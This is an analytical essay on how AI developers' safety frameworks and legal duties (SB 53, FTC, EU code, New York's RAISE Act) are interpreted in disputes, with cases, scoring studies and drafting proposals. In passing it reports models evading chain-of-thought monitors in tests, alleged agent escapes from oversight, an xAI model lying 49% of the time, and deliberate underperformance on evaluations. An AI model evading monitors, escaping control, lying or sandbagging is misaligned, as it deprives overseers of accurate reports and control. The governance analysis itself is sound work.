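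The statute fills part of that gap by requiring a transparency report to summarise the results of assessments made under the framework. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it had to publish a summary of the result. If it made no such assessment, its conduct is hard to reconcile with its statement that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. OpenAI could rely on "where appropriate and practicable", or point out that most of these tiers are exploratory, but those phrases qualify the use of tiers more than the duty to assess the risk.

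OpenAI's best answer is that it published the results under other names. This is convincing for cyberattacks because Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical. Anyone who knows that Astra is Critical therefore also knows that it belongs in Tier 3, even without the label.

The answer is weaker for loss of control. A model is at Tier 2 if it does long, complex tasks broadly as well as an expert and can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that told them to try. It added that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This evidence clearly bears on Tier 2, but it doesn't show whether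 OpenAI thought Astra had reached that tier, because "reliably" has no figure attached and the tests were adversarial.

The Midas Project therefore has a reasonable complaint about loss of control and a weak one about the other categories. Even the first complaint doesn't establish a breach. A court might accept the published evidence as a summary of results, since the statute does not mention tiers, or it might find that a summary of results must include a conclusion.

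### Two documents, one company

OpenAI's reply raises the question of how its two documents fit together. Lawyers usually read related documents from the same source as a whole, using each to help explain the other, and OpenAI invited this reading by writing that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices". OpenAI included no rule for which document prevails if they conflict, though commercial contracts often have one.

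A definition in the Preparedness Framework can clarify a term in the governance framework, but a finding under one does not always answer a question under the other. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm on the scale of thousands of victims, whereas the governance framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI's committee could therefore conclude that it had sufficiently minimised the larger danger without considering whether a model might contribute to a hundred deaths. OpenAI acknowledged in the governance framework that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

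OpenAI also described the governance framework as an explanation of practices set out elsewhere. It had used similar language in its May launch post (OpenAI, 2026), so it did not invent this description for the dispute. But the description doesn't settle the document's legal effect, because OpenAI named the document as its framework under SB 53 and so has to implement and comply with it, whatever else it was for.

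It is harder to decide whether the law also requires OpenAI to comply with the Preparedness Framework. In February, the Midas Project treated that document as legally binding. If the duty to comply covers only the document that OpenAI names, it has not covered the clause on misaligned models since 28 May, because the governance framework has no equivalent clause. A critic could reply that SB 53 defines a framework as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that the Preparedness Framework fits this definition whatever OpenAI calls it.

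OpenAI has the better argument from the text. The statute requires "a" framework, which suggests one identifiable document. OpenAI's governance framework also refers readers to one particular appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it approves deployments, and a reference to one part of a document does not usually incorporate the whole. Still, the ban on misleading statements covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document. If OpenAI described a safeguard in the Preparedness Framework and failed to apply it, it could not escape that ban by pointing out that the promise was voluntary.

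Different people at OpenAI also handle changes to the two texts. The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework, while OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the governance framework and determine which are required. A successor who asks what a clause means may therefore get an engineer's reading of the Preparedness Framework but a lawyer's reading of the governance framework.

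### What a consumer would understand

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company over its public statements without first deciding what a safety framework requires. Federal law bans deceptive business practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point likely to affect their choices. The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. If reasonable consumers take two meanings from a claim and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one.

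The FTC's rule is harder on the drafter than contra proferentem, which applies only after other interpretive tools have failed to resolve an ambiguity. A company can lose even if its own reading is reasonable, because another reasonable reading was misleading. The commission also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so a later clarification cannot supply one.

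The rule applies more easily to advertising than to the table cells of a safety framework. Few customers read the Preparedness Framework, and it would be hard to show that the clause on misaligned models influenced anyone's decision to pay for ChatGPT. Plainer claims are easier to challenge. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the example of a sales presentation that tells a business its AI agents run in contained environments. A company takes a similar risk if its marketing repeats a framework's promises without their conditions.

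On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Brinsa reports that the investigation began in the summer (before the Hugging Face disclosure, according to officials) and that the commission planned to ask METR for information. By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. When the commission confirmed the investigation, it did not say whether it was considering a deception case or an unfairness case. An unfairness case would depend on whether consumers suffered, or were likely to suffer, substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid. It might not involve any disputed wording.

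State officials have used consumer law too. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. California sued OpenAI on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

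The caption of that complaint cites California's unfair competition law and its nuisance law, not SB 53. Under the unfair competition law, a court asks whether members of the public are likely to be deceived. That test may suit the state better than a dispute over clauses, since a general assurance of "constant oversight" needs much less interpretation than a table of thresholds. Four advocacy groups used the same law that month to sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

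### The European code and New York's law

The European Union publishes a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Signing is voluntary, and developers that follow the code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

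The code's safety and security chapter, completed in July 2025, includes instructions for interpreting it. In an opening recital, signatories accept that its commitments and measures are to be read in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, the code's term for the gravest dangers from the most capable models. The recital calls for "purposive interpretation" because AI develops quickly and the chapter has to remain effective. Terms in the glossary keep their defined meanings. If people disagree in good faith about the appendix that identifies systemic risks, they are to consider the probability and severity of the harm.

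That last provision is an unusual tie-breaker because it makes the answer depend on the size of the danger, rather than favouring the author or the public. But it covers only one appendix, and the whole recital governs the code rather than each company's own framework. An official could still reasonably apply the same method to a framework, since a signatory writes its framework to implement the code. METR (2025) published a template for such a framework, drawn mainly from the code's safety chapter, with headings for risk acceptance and for estimated timelines to higher tiers.

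In California, OpenAI's governance framework is the complete framework, but in Europe OpenAI presents it as the "publicly available summary" of a separate Safety and Security Framework. An omission from the document therefore means different things in the two places. If it has no tiers for harmful manipulation, a Californian judge can treat the text as complete, while a European official would first want to check whether the full version has them.

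A purposive reading could make a European official stricter about the same silence on manipulation, which is one of the four systemic risks the code names. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with manipulation better than tests before release. The official would ask how well that monitoring works and, if it works well, might accept it in place of a tier. Publication matters less to the AI Office than to a Californian court, because signatories send the office their reports on each model directly. OpenAI could satisfy one authority about Astra's tier for loss of control and still be found in breach by the other.

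New York officials will soon be interpreting safety frameworks too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists the state's RAISE Act with laws from California and Illinois as enacted legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the largest developers. The office could explain how it interprets a commonly used phrase before anyone is accused of a breach, whereas prosecutors usually explain their interpretation when they file a lawsuit.

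### No ruling so far

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator had ruled on what a disputed clause in a safety framework means, as far as the public record shows. After the February dispute, Nolan asked the California Attorney General's office whether it was investigating. The office replied that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Neither that dispute nor the one over tiers appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53.

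The November lawsuits may not produce a ruling on what a clause means either. A judge could decide whether OpenAI misled the public about its tests without interpreting either of its frameworks, and a settlement could impose new safeguards without determining what the frameworks required.

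## Which readings developers, critics and ordinary readers choose

With no ruling to follow, each side in a dispute can choose how to read a clause. The table below covers eight disputes in which outsiders publicly argued that a developer had fallen short of a particular commitment or had misdescribed an earlier promise.

The classification covers only what people said. A speaker appeals to *text* by pointing to a clause's wording, definitions or layout, or by claiming that its meaning is plain. A speaker appeals to *purpose* by saying what the clause or document is for, or which danger it guards against, and to *intent* by saying what the drafters or the company meant. "None" marks a side that only asserted compliance, argued about the facts or claimed an exception, without appealing to text, purpose or intent.

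| Clause | Developer's stance | Critics' stance | Developer's reading required | Critics' reading required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safeguards against misaligned models (February 2026) | Intent, with some text: the "intended meaning" includes an autonomy condition found elsewhere in the row | Text: the requirement has no such condition | Nothing until a High cyber model also has long-range autonomy | Safeguards for every High cyber model in large-scale internal use |
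| OpenAI: the same clause (July 2026) | None: the company was reviewing the incident | None: critics adopted OpenAI's reading and argued about the facts | Safeguards, if the models had long-range autonomy | The same |
| OpenAI: Critical threshold for cybersecurity (July 2026) | None: OpenAI did not rate the models Critical or say which words they failed to meet | Text: "a plain reading" covers the models | Safeguards for High | A halt until OpenAI had specified Critical standards |
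| OpenAI: risk tiers in its governance framework (September 2026) | Purpose: the document explains how existing practices fit the law | Text: the document sets out tiers that OpenAI did not report | No published tiers | A published tier for each new model in each category |
| Anthropic: who counts as an insider (November 2025) | Purpose, with some text and intent: the standard was mainly for stopping terrorists | Text: "corporate espionage teams" are on the list of attackers | No protection against senior staff at cloud companies | Protection against them, or an explicit exception |
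| Anthropic: the 2023 commitment to pause (February 2026) | Purpose, in Holden Karnofsky's personal defence: the aim was urgent work on safeguards | Text and purpose: Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy", so as to bind itself under pressure | Urgent work, with no long pause as a core goal | A pause, even if rivals carried on |
| Google: new evaluations after an update (February 2026) | None: the new mode ran on a model Google had already evaluated | Text: the gain was "a material increase in performance" | No new evaluations | New evaluations |
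| xAI: limit on lying (August 2025) | None: an unwritten exception for coding models | Text and purpose: the rule covers any model, and one that acts is riskier than one that talks | Nothing, for a coding model | No release above 50% |

Critics appealed to the text in seven of the eight disputes. Developers did so in two, each time to support another argument. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that in February OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous", which supported its account of what it had meant. Developers gave interpretive reasons in four disputes, and in each the main reason was purpose or intent.

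### Role or convenience

Outsiders seem to interpret commitments by their wording, while insiders explain what the wording was meant to achieve. Both have some reason to do so, since outsiders have little more than the published text, while staff remember the meetings about it.

But the way disputes arise would produce the same pattern. A critic can accuse a company of breaking a clause only if the wording seems to require more than the company did. If the wording is lenient and only the aim is strict, the critic will probably complain instead that the document is weak, as AI Lab Watch did about "sufficiently minimize". Most public accusations of breach therefore concern clauses whose wording supports the critic's case.

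Cases where the wording favours the company are a better test, and in those cases critics have relied on something other than the wording. Those who objected to Claude 3 relied on private assurances they remembered, and Elon Musk relied on the founders' emails. xAI released a model that lied 49% of the time, just under its limit of 50%. Gallagher still included the case in a survey of companies testing their own commitments, although a complaint could rest only on the limit's purpose. These examples suggest that critics choose whichever method of interpretation helps their case.

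There is hardly any such test for developers. In these eight disputes, no developer defended itself mainly by insisting on the literal wording of a clause. In the dispute over risk tiers, OpenAI could have pointed to its qualification "where appropriate and practicable", but its published reply relied on the document's purpose. Anthropic chose an inconvenient reading in its 2024 review, where it counted its late tests as a shortfall. But nobody had accused it of anything at the time, and the admission did it little harm.

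Eight disputes are too few to support much more than this, and half concern OpenAI. The Midas Project, or Gallagher writing for it, supplied most of the critics' case in six, so the critics' column may largely reflect one organisation's habits. The cases are also a selection of failures. Gallagher sees "a consistent pattern" in which commitments seem to give way when they conflict with shipping a model, but a launch that staff quietly delayed because of a strict reading would probably never have become a public dispute. The classification is a matter of judgment too, and someone else might count xAI's exception for coding models as an appeal to purpose.

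### Scoring promises to the White House

Academic graders have less to gain from a particular answer than critics in a dispute, and they have to apply one method to every company. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded 16 companies on eight commitments. Fifteen had made the commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies had promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights and research the risks to society. The wording gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough.

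The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per commitment, and took the wording of each indicator directly from the commitments. They then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports, and used an AI search tool to supplement their own searches. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. A company got a 1 if its documents showed that it had kept that part of the promise, and a 0 otherwise.

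The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple was last at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the rest.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure fits the individual scores. No company met all three indicators, and even if the other five had each met two, the average would be below 21%.

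The highest average score, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. Many companies earned their score without doing anything, because they made no models of that kind. A strict textualist would agree that a company can't break a promise about products it doesn't make, but a score given on that basis doesn't measure how the company behaves. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%.

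### How the graders settled vague wording

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 combinations (75.6%). Since a little over half of the final scores were positive, two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements, along with differences in how much detail companies published. The whole team discussed each disagreement until it settled on a score, and wrote more specific criteria as it went.

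For instance, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams. The graders gave the point if a company named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. "Adequate" is still vague, but it is easier to apply than "empower". The graders also interpreted sharing information with the government as sharing non-public information, so belonging to a government-run consortium on AI safety, as every company did, was not enough. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point, because they had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

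The graders started from the text and turned to purpose when the text did not settle a question. They describe their criteria as an interpretation of "the goals underlying the commitments" that stays within the language and scope of the promises. They used no evidence of what anyone at the White House or the companies privately meant.

For the vaguest promises, they also needed a rule for doubtful cases, so they credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other actions went against the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the paper notes that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

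The companies got the benefit of the doubt about what their promises meant, much as a state does under the international rules on unilateral promises, but not about whether they had kept them. A company that published nothing scored zero, although only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might have kept a promise without publishing any evidence, and that it may have good reasons not to describe its security. A zero therefore does not mean that a company broke its promise, and a 1 for a vague promise may mean only that the company did something relevant.

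The graders also had to interpret the scope of the commitments, which the White House changed between July and September 2023. The July text covered models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, while the September text covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under a strict reading of the July text, a company that trailed the field might have had no models covered by its promises. The graders avoided this problem by scoring every company on its flagship model, but this may have given some July signatories a wider duty than they had accepted.

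### What the framework demands and what it allows

Coggins and colleagues analysed version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework by asking what it would lead OpenAI's decision-makers to do, or let them do. Their method comes from affordance theory, which psychologists and designers use to study the actions that an object makes possible. For example, a "staff only" sign discourages visitors from going through a door, while a lock stops them. The researchers similarly sort a document's features by whether they allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action. They treat only demands and refusals as impossible to work around.

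They applied these labels to passages about three decision-makers: OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate, the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They also compared the risks OpenAI chose to evaluate with a list of 24 categories compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Coggins and colleagues found no demands in OpenAI's framework. By their reading, it requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks, encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones. The only refusal they found restrains the safety staff. OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster", so the group cannot block a decision by the leadership. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices".

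That is hard to reconcile with the wording at first. OpenAI wrote that covered systems above the High threshold "are required to have robust and effective safeguards" before deployment. It also wrote that "we won't deploy" its most capable models until it has built safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. It used the verb "require" again in the table of thresholds, which includes an instruction to "halt further development" for Critical models. In ordinary English these are demands. Coggins and colleagues quote none of these sentences in the tables where they classify the duties of the three decision-makers. They quote mainly passages about who decides and how.

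The explanation is that Coggins and colleagues reserve "demand" for something that a person cannot get around, whereas a lawyer would call a sentence mandatory if it leaves the person bound by it no choice about what to do. They point out that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". On that test, hardly any written promise could be a demand, and even a statute is only words on a page until officials and courts enforce it. Their method allows for enforcement, since it covers the conditions under which a feature has its effect, including institutional legitimacy. But Coggins and colleagues did not systematically study the legal setting, and their paper appeared in September 2025, before California's law took effect.

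A stronger argument for the sceptics is that the chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or decide without the group. If that power extends to waiving safeguards, "required" means only "required unless the chief executive decides otherwise". A textualist can reply that, read together, the passages let the leadership decide which safeguards are good enough but not whether a High model needs any. Some of the wording also supports the sceptics, since the requirements appear in a column headed "guidelines" and OpenAI's introduction describes the safeguards as the kinds "we expect to need".

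Some of the researchers' labels are too severe. They say OpenAI encourages the deployment of "medium" models because it removed the terms "low" and "medium", which had not affected its procedures. Removing a category leaves a company free to deploy such models, which is closer to "allow" on the researchers' own scale. They also say OpenAI asks for "undisruptive" recommendations, but the sentence they label this way adds that the recommendations must still mitigate the risk of severe harm. They doubt the board committee's independence because the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-led it, but they cite the May 2024 announcement of its creation, and he left the committee that September.

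Their conclusion is right about enforcement, because nothing in the document can make OpenAI keep its word, and the board "may" reverse a decision but need not. The conclusion would be wrong if it meant that OpenAI promised nothing. The February dispute depended on what OpenAI had promised, and a critic could accept every label in the affordance analysis and still argue that the company had broken a promise, even though the document did not force it to keep that promise.

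### Experiments on letter and spirit

Psychologists and legal philosophers have tested how ordinary people, rather than critics or graders, read rules. They describe an incident that breaks only the letter of a rule, or only its spirit, and ask whether the person involved broke the rule.

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen 2022) reports the largest set of studies, with 5,794 participants in total, including a survey experiment in 15 countries. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the scenarios, in which a law meant to prevent accidents punishes drivers if a breath test finds any trace of alcohol. A driver who has just used a mouthwash containing alcohol breaks the law's text without defeating its purpose, while a driver who has taken ecstasy does the opposite.

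Both text and purpose influenced the answers, but people mostly followed the text. How strongly they did so varied markedly between countries, depending on how much their moral view of the act affected their judgment of whether it broke the rule. Legal experts were more likely than laypeople to set their moral view aside, and so relied more on the text.

The team also tested why textualism might be attractive. In a two-player game without communication, participants had an incentive to match each other's answers about whether someone had broken a rule. This incentive made them follow the rule's literal meaning more closely. Two strangers may disagree about a rule's purpose or how much a violation matters, but each can expect the other to have read the same words.

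Some of the same researchers had earlier run four experiments on the dispute between H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller over vehicles in the park. The experiments were in Portuguese, and most of the 1,011 volunteers were Brazilian. In the first, 272 people considered a restaurant's ban on dogs, which the owner had introduced after one dog annoyed the customers. Almost all of them (97%) thought that a badly behaved dog broke the rule, while 48% thought that a guide dog did and 7% thought that a goldfish did.

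The second experiment used four rules, including the ban on vehicles and a ban on shoes in a house whose owner wanted clean floors. Each of 200 participants saw cases that broke a rule's text, defeated its purpose, did both or did neither. For example, wearing brand-new shoes indoors breaks only the text of the shoe rule, while walking in with muddy bare feet defeats only its purpose. The estimated probability that a participant would find a violation was 62% when a case broke only the text and 22% when it defeated only the purpose. The pattern was the same among participants with legal training.

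The results so far favour Hart, but the next two experiments complicate them. In the third, 175 people considered 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates a text message under a law against texting at the wheel. Each participant judged only one thing about a case: whether the person in it had broken the rule, had done what the rule's words describe, or deserved blame. Averaged by case, judgments that someone had broken the rule correlated about as strongly with blame (0.61) as with the literal wording (0.55).

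The fourth experiment, with 364 people, returned to clear cases and varied the questions. Participants rated their agreement that someone had broken the rule on a scale from 1 to 7. When the researchers asked only this question, breaking only the text and defeating only the purpose scored nearly the same, at 3.46 and 3.54. When they added a question about blame, the scores were 4.58 and 3.45. The researchers prefer the explanation that people who can express their moral view in one answer leave it out of the other. Time to think seems to have a similar effect, since people rely more on their moral instincts when they have to answer quickly and move towards the letter of a rule when they can reflect.

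In these experiments, the researchers told participants what each rule was for. In *Purposes in law and in life*, Almeida, Knobe and colleagues asked how people decide what a rule's purpose is. It might be the purpose the rule's maker originally intended, the one that best justifies the rule morally, or the one the rule now serves in practice. Across four studies with laypeople and lawyers, current practice mattered most. Earlier research on physical objects had found the same. If a community stops drinking through certain metal tubes and uses them only as wind chimes, people tend to think the tubes are for making sounds. One person's private use of an object doesn't have this effect.

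### From volunteers to company staff

None of these experiments used a clause from a safety framework, but parts of them bear on how staff apply one. Successors often can't ask the drafters what they meant, and the public can't ask either group. The coordination game suggests that people in this position will converge on the literal wording. The game is a weaker comparison for staff inside a company, because they can talk to each other. A committee can agree on a meaning in one meeting, use it for a year, and may then discover that outsiders, who had only the published text, settled on another.

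The finding about current practice matters for purposivism in particular, because a successor who asks what a clause is for may describe what the company now uses it for and sincerely take this to be the original aim. In the experiments' scenarios, the person who made the rule also changed its use. Almeida and colleagues say they do not know whether other people can change a rule's purpose in the same way, and at a company other people usually make the change. Some clauses also have no current practice, as with OpenAI's clause on misaligned models before February 2026.

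If people read safety frameworks as they read the rule about shoes, some of their judgments about breaches will seem odd from a safety standpoint. Based on the Brazilian figures, ordinary readers would be much more likely to find a violation in Anthropic's late tests, which broke the letter of its policy but did little harm, than in xAI's release at 49%, which kept to the letter of its policy but did little for honesty.

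The result about legal experts may not apply to company lawyers. The experts in the study were judging strangers and had no client, while a company's lawyer also has to find a reading that the company can accept. The result therefore may not show that OpenAI's governance framework, which lawyers look after, gets a closer reading than its Preparedness Framework.

Most of the experiments also set a clear text against a clear purpose, whereas the wording of the misalignment clause is unclear. The closest match is the set of borderline cases in the third Brazilian experiment, where blame affected readers' judgments about as much as the wording did. The volunteers had nothing to gain from their answers, unlike staff with a launch date or a watchdog that has made a public accusation. If blame influences these readers too, employees who think their company acted responsibly will tend to find that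 it kept the rule, critics who think it was reckless will tend to find a breach, and both will believe they have only read the clause.

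## Writing clauses that later staff can apply

A drafter cannot choose who will apply a clause later or what those people will have at stake, but can leave them fewer readings to choose from. Lawyers who write statutes and contracts have standard devices for this, and each removes a particular kind of doubt at some cost:

| Device | Doubt it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Defined terms | Which sense a word has, or where a vague word stops | A bad definition binds as firmly as a good one |
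| Stated purpose | Which reading to prefer when the words allow two | Readers may turn the purpose into an extra condition |
| Official comments with worked cases | How the rule applies to a hard case that the drafters foresaw | Readers may assume that the rule does not cover cases left out |
| Rule for conflicts | Which clause or document prevails | A careless sentence in the senior document beats a careful one in the junior |
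| Default for doubtful cases | What to do when the text or the evidence gives no answer | Harmless models carry a burden, or dangerous ones escape it |
| Named interpreter | Who decides | The interpreter may have an interest in the answer, or the post may disappear |
| Duty to publish a clarification before the release it affects | Which reading was in force at the launch | Delay, and a reason for staff not to admit that a clause is unclear |

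### Devices already in use

A definition leaves little room for argument when it includes a calculation. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research refers to "double the rate of progress", and in version 3.4 of its policy Anthropic works through an example. If developers normally triple their computing power and triple the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than the 18-fold gain a reader might have calculated without the example.

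Anthropic also declined to adopt a statutory definition of "catastrophic risk". It explains in a footnote that it uses the term "in its plain meaning" and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. The policy therefore doesn't include California's figure of 50 deaths. But Anthropic's main examples, existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems", have no clear boundary.

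OpenAI stated a purpose for each threshold in its table's risk column, where it later found its autonomy condition. A note on how to read the table would have settled the matter. OpenAI could have written that the risk column explains the safeguards without limiting them, or that each safeguard applies only when the risk beside it is present. Anthropic has such a note for the column that summarises its own plans, which readers should treat "as an overview, not as indicating any separate or additional plans". An instruction to interpret purposively, like the one in the European code, would not have been enough, because each side could describe the purpose in its own way.

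The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted for sales and other business dealings, has an official comment after each section, often with examples. The comments do not bind judges, but judges give them considerable weight. Anthropic's July 2026 answer about progress that is steady or slowing despite AI's help works similarly, because the change log also explains that such a trend might simply continue instead of accelerating. That reason is more useful than the answer because a successor can apply it to cases nobody has listed.

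Rules for which document to follow when two conflict are less common. OpenAI has none for its two frameworks. Anthropic puts legal requirements that go beyond its policy into separate documents, but does not say which document staff should follow in a conflict.

Defaults can deal with doubt about facts or doubt about meaning, and those in the frameworks mostly deal with facts. If a model deliberately underperforms on tests, OpenAI promises either to find a test that overcomes this or to assume a "conservative upper bound" of the model's ability. OpenAI has also treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out, but its governance framework describes that as past practice, not a promise. By contrast, Anthropic's promises to delay development apply only when it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, so it is free to proceed if the evidence is doubtful.

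Anthropic assigns "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves decisions to develop and deploy models. The officer may therefore have to interpret a clause that stands in the way of a launch they are considering. Anthropic has a better arrangement for one term. A public risk report counts as "significantly redacted" if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company) judges that it does. On the natural reading of "or", any one of the four is enough, so an executive who wants the more convenient answer cannot overrule the others.

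Naming a single post is also risky because the post may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI listed its head of preparedness among those who may propose changes to the governance framework. By August, the existence of the preparedness team was in dispute. The listing does little harm because several other officers can also propose changes. But if only the head of preparedness could interpret a clause, that clause would have needed to name a substitute.

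Neither company has a general duty to clarify a clause before a release. Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy on or before the date it takes effect, while OpenAI allows itself 30 days to publish after a material update to its governance framework. Both rules cover amendments, but if Anthropic's officer settles an unclear clause without changing the text, the policy does not require Anthropic to tell anyone outside the company.

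Companies should be able to publish a two-sentence reading of a clause quickly, since this should be no harder than publishing a finding about a model's capabilities. On 7 August, OpenAI published a conclusion about Astra's cyber capability that it had reached the night before, almost four weeks before the model's system card came out.

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind defined its thresholds, called critical capability levels, and left the approval of safeguards to internal governance bodies. Google could have avoided much of the argument over Deep Think by including a worked example that showed whether a new reasoning mode for an existing model needs new evaluations.

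### Three versions of one clause

A drafter could have fixed either reading of OpenAI's clause on misaligned models in a sentence or two, or left the decision to a named body:

- **Strict.** Before large-scale internal deployment of any model at High for cybersecurity, require safeguards against misalignment that meet the High standard. Test evidence that the model lacks long-range autonomy may satisfy this requirement.
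- **Conditional.** Before large-scale internal deployment of a model that is at High for cybersecurity and also has long-range autonomy, require safeguards against misalignment that meet the High standard.
- **Judgment.** Before large-scale internal deployment of any model at High for cybersecurity, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has long-range autonomy. Unless the group finds from test evidence that it does not, require safeguards against misalignment that meet the High standard. OpenAI publishes the finding and the reasons before it releases the model.

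Suppose a new model has High capability in cybersecurity, nobody has a reliable test of its autonomy, and OpenAI wants to give the model to all its engineers.

Under the strict version, the engineers have to wait for the safeguards. OpenAI cannot argue that the model is unable to act alone, because it has not measured that. It needs safeguards such as monitoring that can stop a harmful action or tight limits on what the model can reach. If the model turns out to be harmless on its own, the company will have spent time and money on safeguards it did not need, but it can avoid that expense next time by developing a good test.

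The conditional version is clear but doesn't settle this case, because the duty depends on whether the model has long-range autonomy, and nobody knows whether it does. Staff who have no finding of autonomy will probably go ahead. If the model does have autonomy, OpenAI will have broken its promise without realising it, and where a law requires compliance with the framework, good faith may not be a defence. This version also gives the company the least reason to develop a test, since a positive result could only add to its duties.

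With no test evidence, the Safety Advisory Group cannot make the finding that the judgment version demands, so the safeguards are required, as they are under the strict version. The two versions differ when there is partial evidence, such as the substitute tests that OpenAI used for GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the judgment version, the group could accept those tests and waive the safeguards. Critics might call the evidence thin, but they would be disputing the group's published reasons rather than the columns of a table.

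The judgment version could leave a successor with a new doubt about whether the chief executive may overturn the group's finding, because OpenAI gives its leadership "all final decisions" elsewhere in the framework. A drafter could settle this by adding one sentence. All three versions also keep the phrase "large-scale", which could be replaced with a number of users or a share of the staff.

When a model's autonomy hasn't been measured, the default matters more than the choice between readings. A drafter who preferred OpenAI's reading could keep the autonomy condition and add that OpenAI will treat a model as having long-range autonomy until tests show otherwise. This default would have settled most of the February dispute, because OpenAI's case depended on treating a lack of evidence as showing that the model lacked autonomy.

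### Testing a clause for disagreement

Drafters are poor judges of their own clarity because they know what they meant. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure how much other readers disagree about the meaning of rules given to AI models. In the training method it examines, one model uses written principles to critique and compare answers, and another model learns from those judgments. If the judging model reads a principle inconsistently, the training is inconsistent too.

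The researchers rephrased 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic had published for its Claude models, turning each into a requirement such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". They drew real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and set aside 5,000 for the final tests. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, judged whether the chatbot's replies complied.

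To measure disagreement, He and colleagues used Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of judges who gave each answer. For a yes-or-no question, using base-2 logarithms, H is 0 if the judges all agree and 1 if they split evenly. A four-to-one split gives 0.72.

At least one of the five judges dissented in more than half of the conversations tested for 20 of the 56 rules, and in more than 85% for two of those rules. One of the two required replies to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to do in an answer about spreadsheets.

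The researchers then tried two remedies. The first was to constrain the interpreters. They wrote 12 instructions on how to read a rule: one narrow and roughly textualist, one broad and roughly purposivist, and ten based on canons of interpretation. They tested each instruction by giving it to all five judges. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no instruction. Many instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

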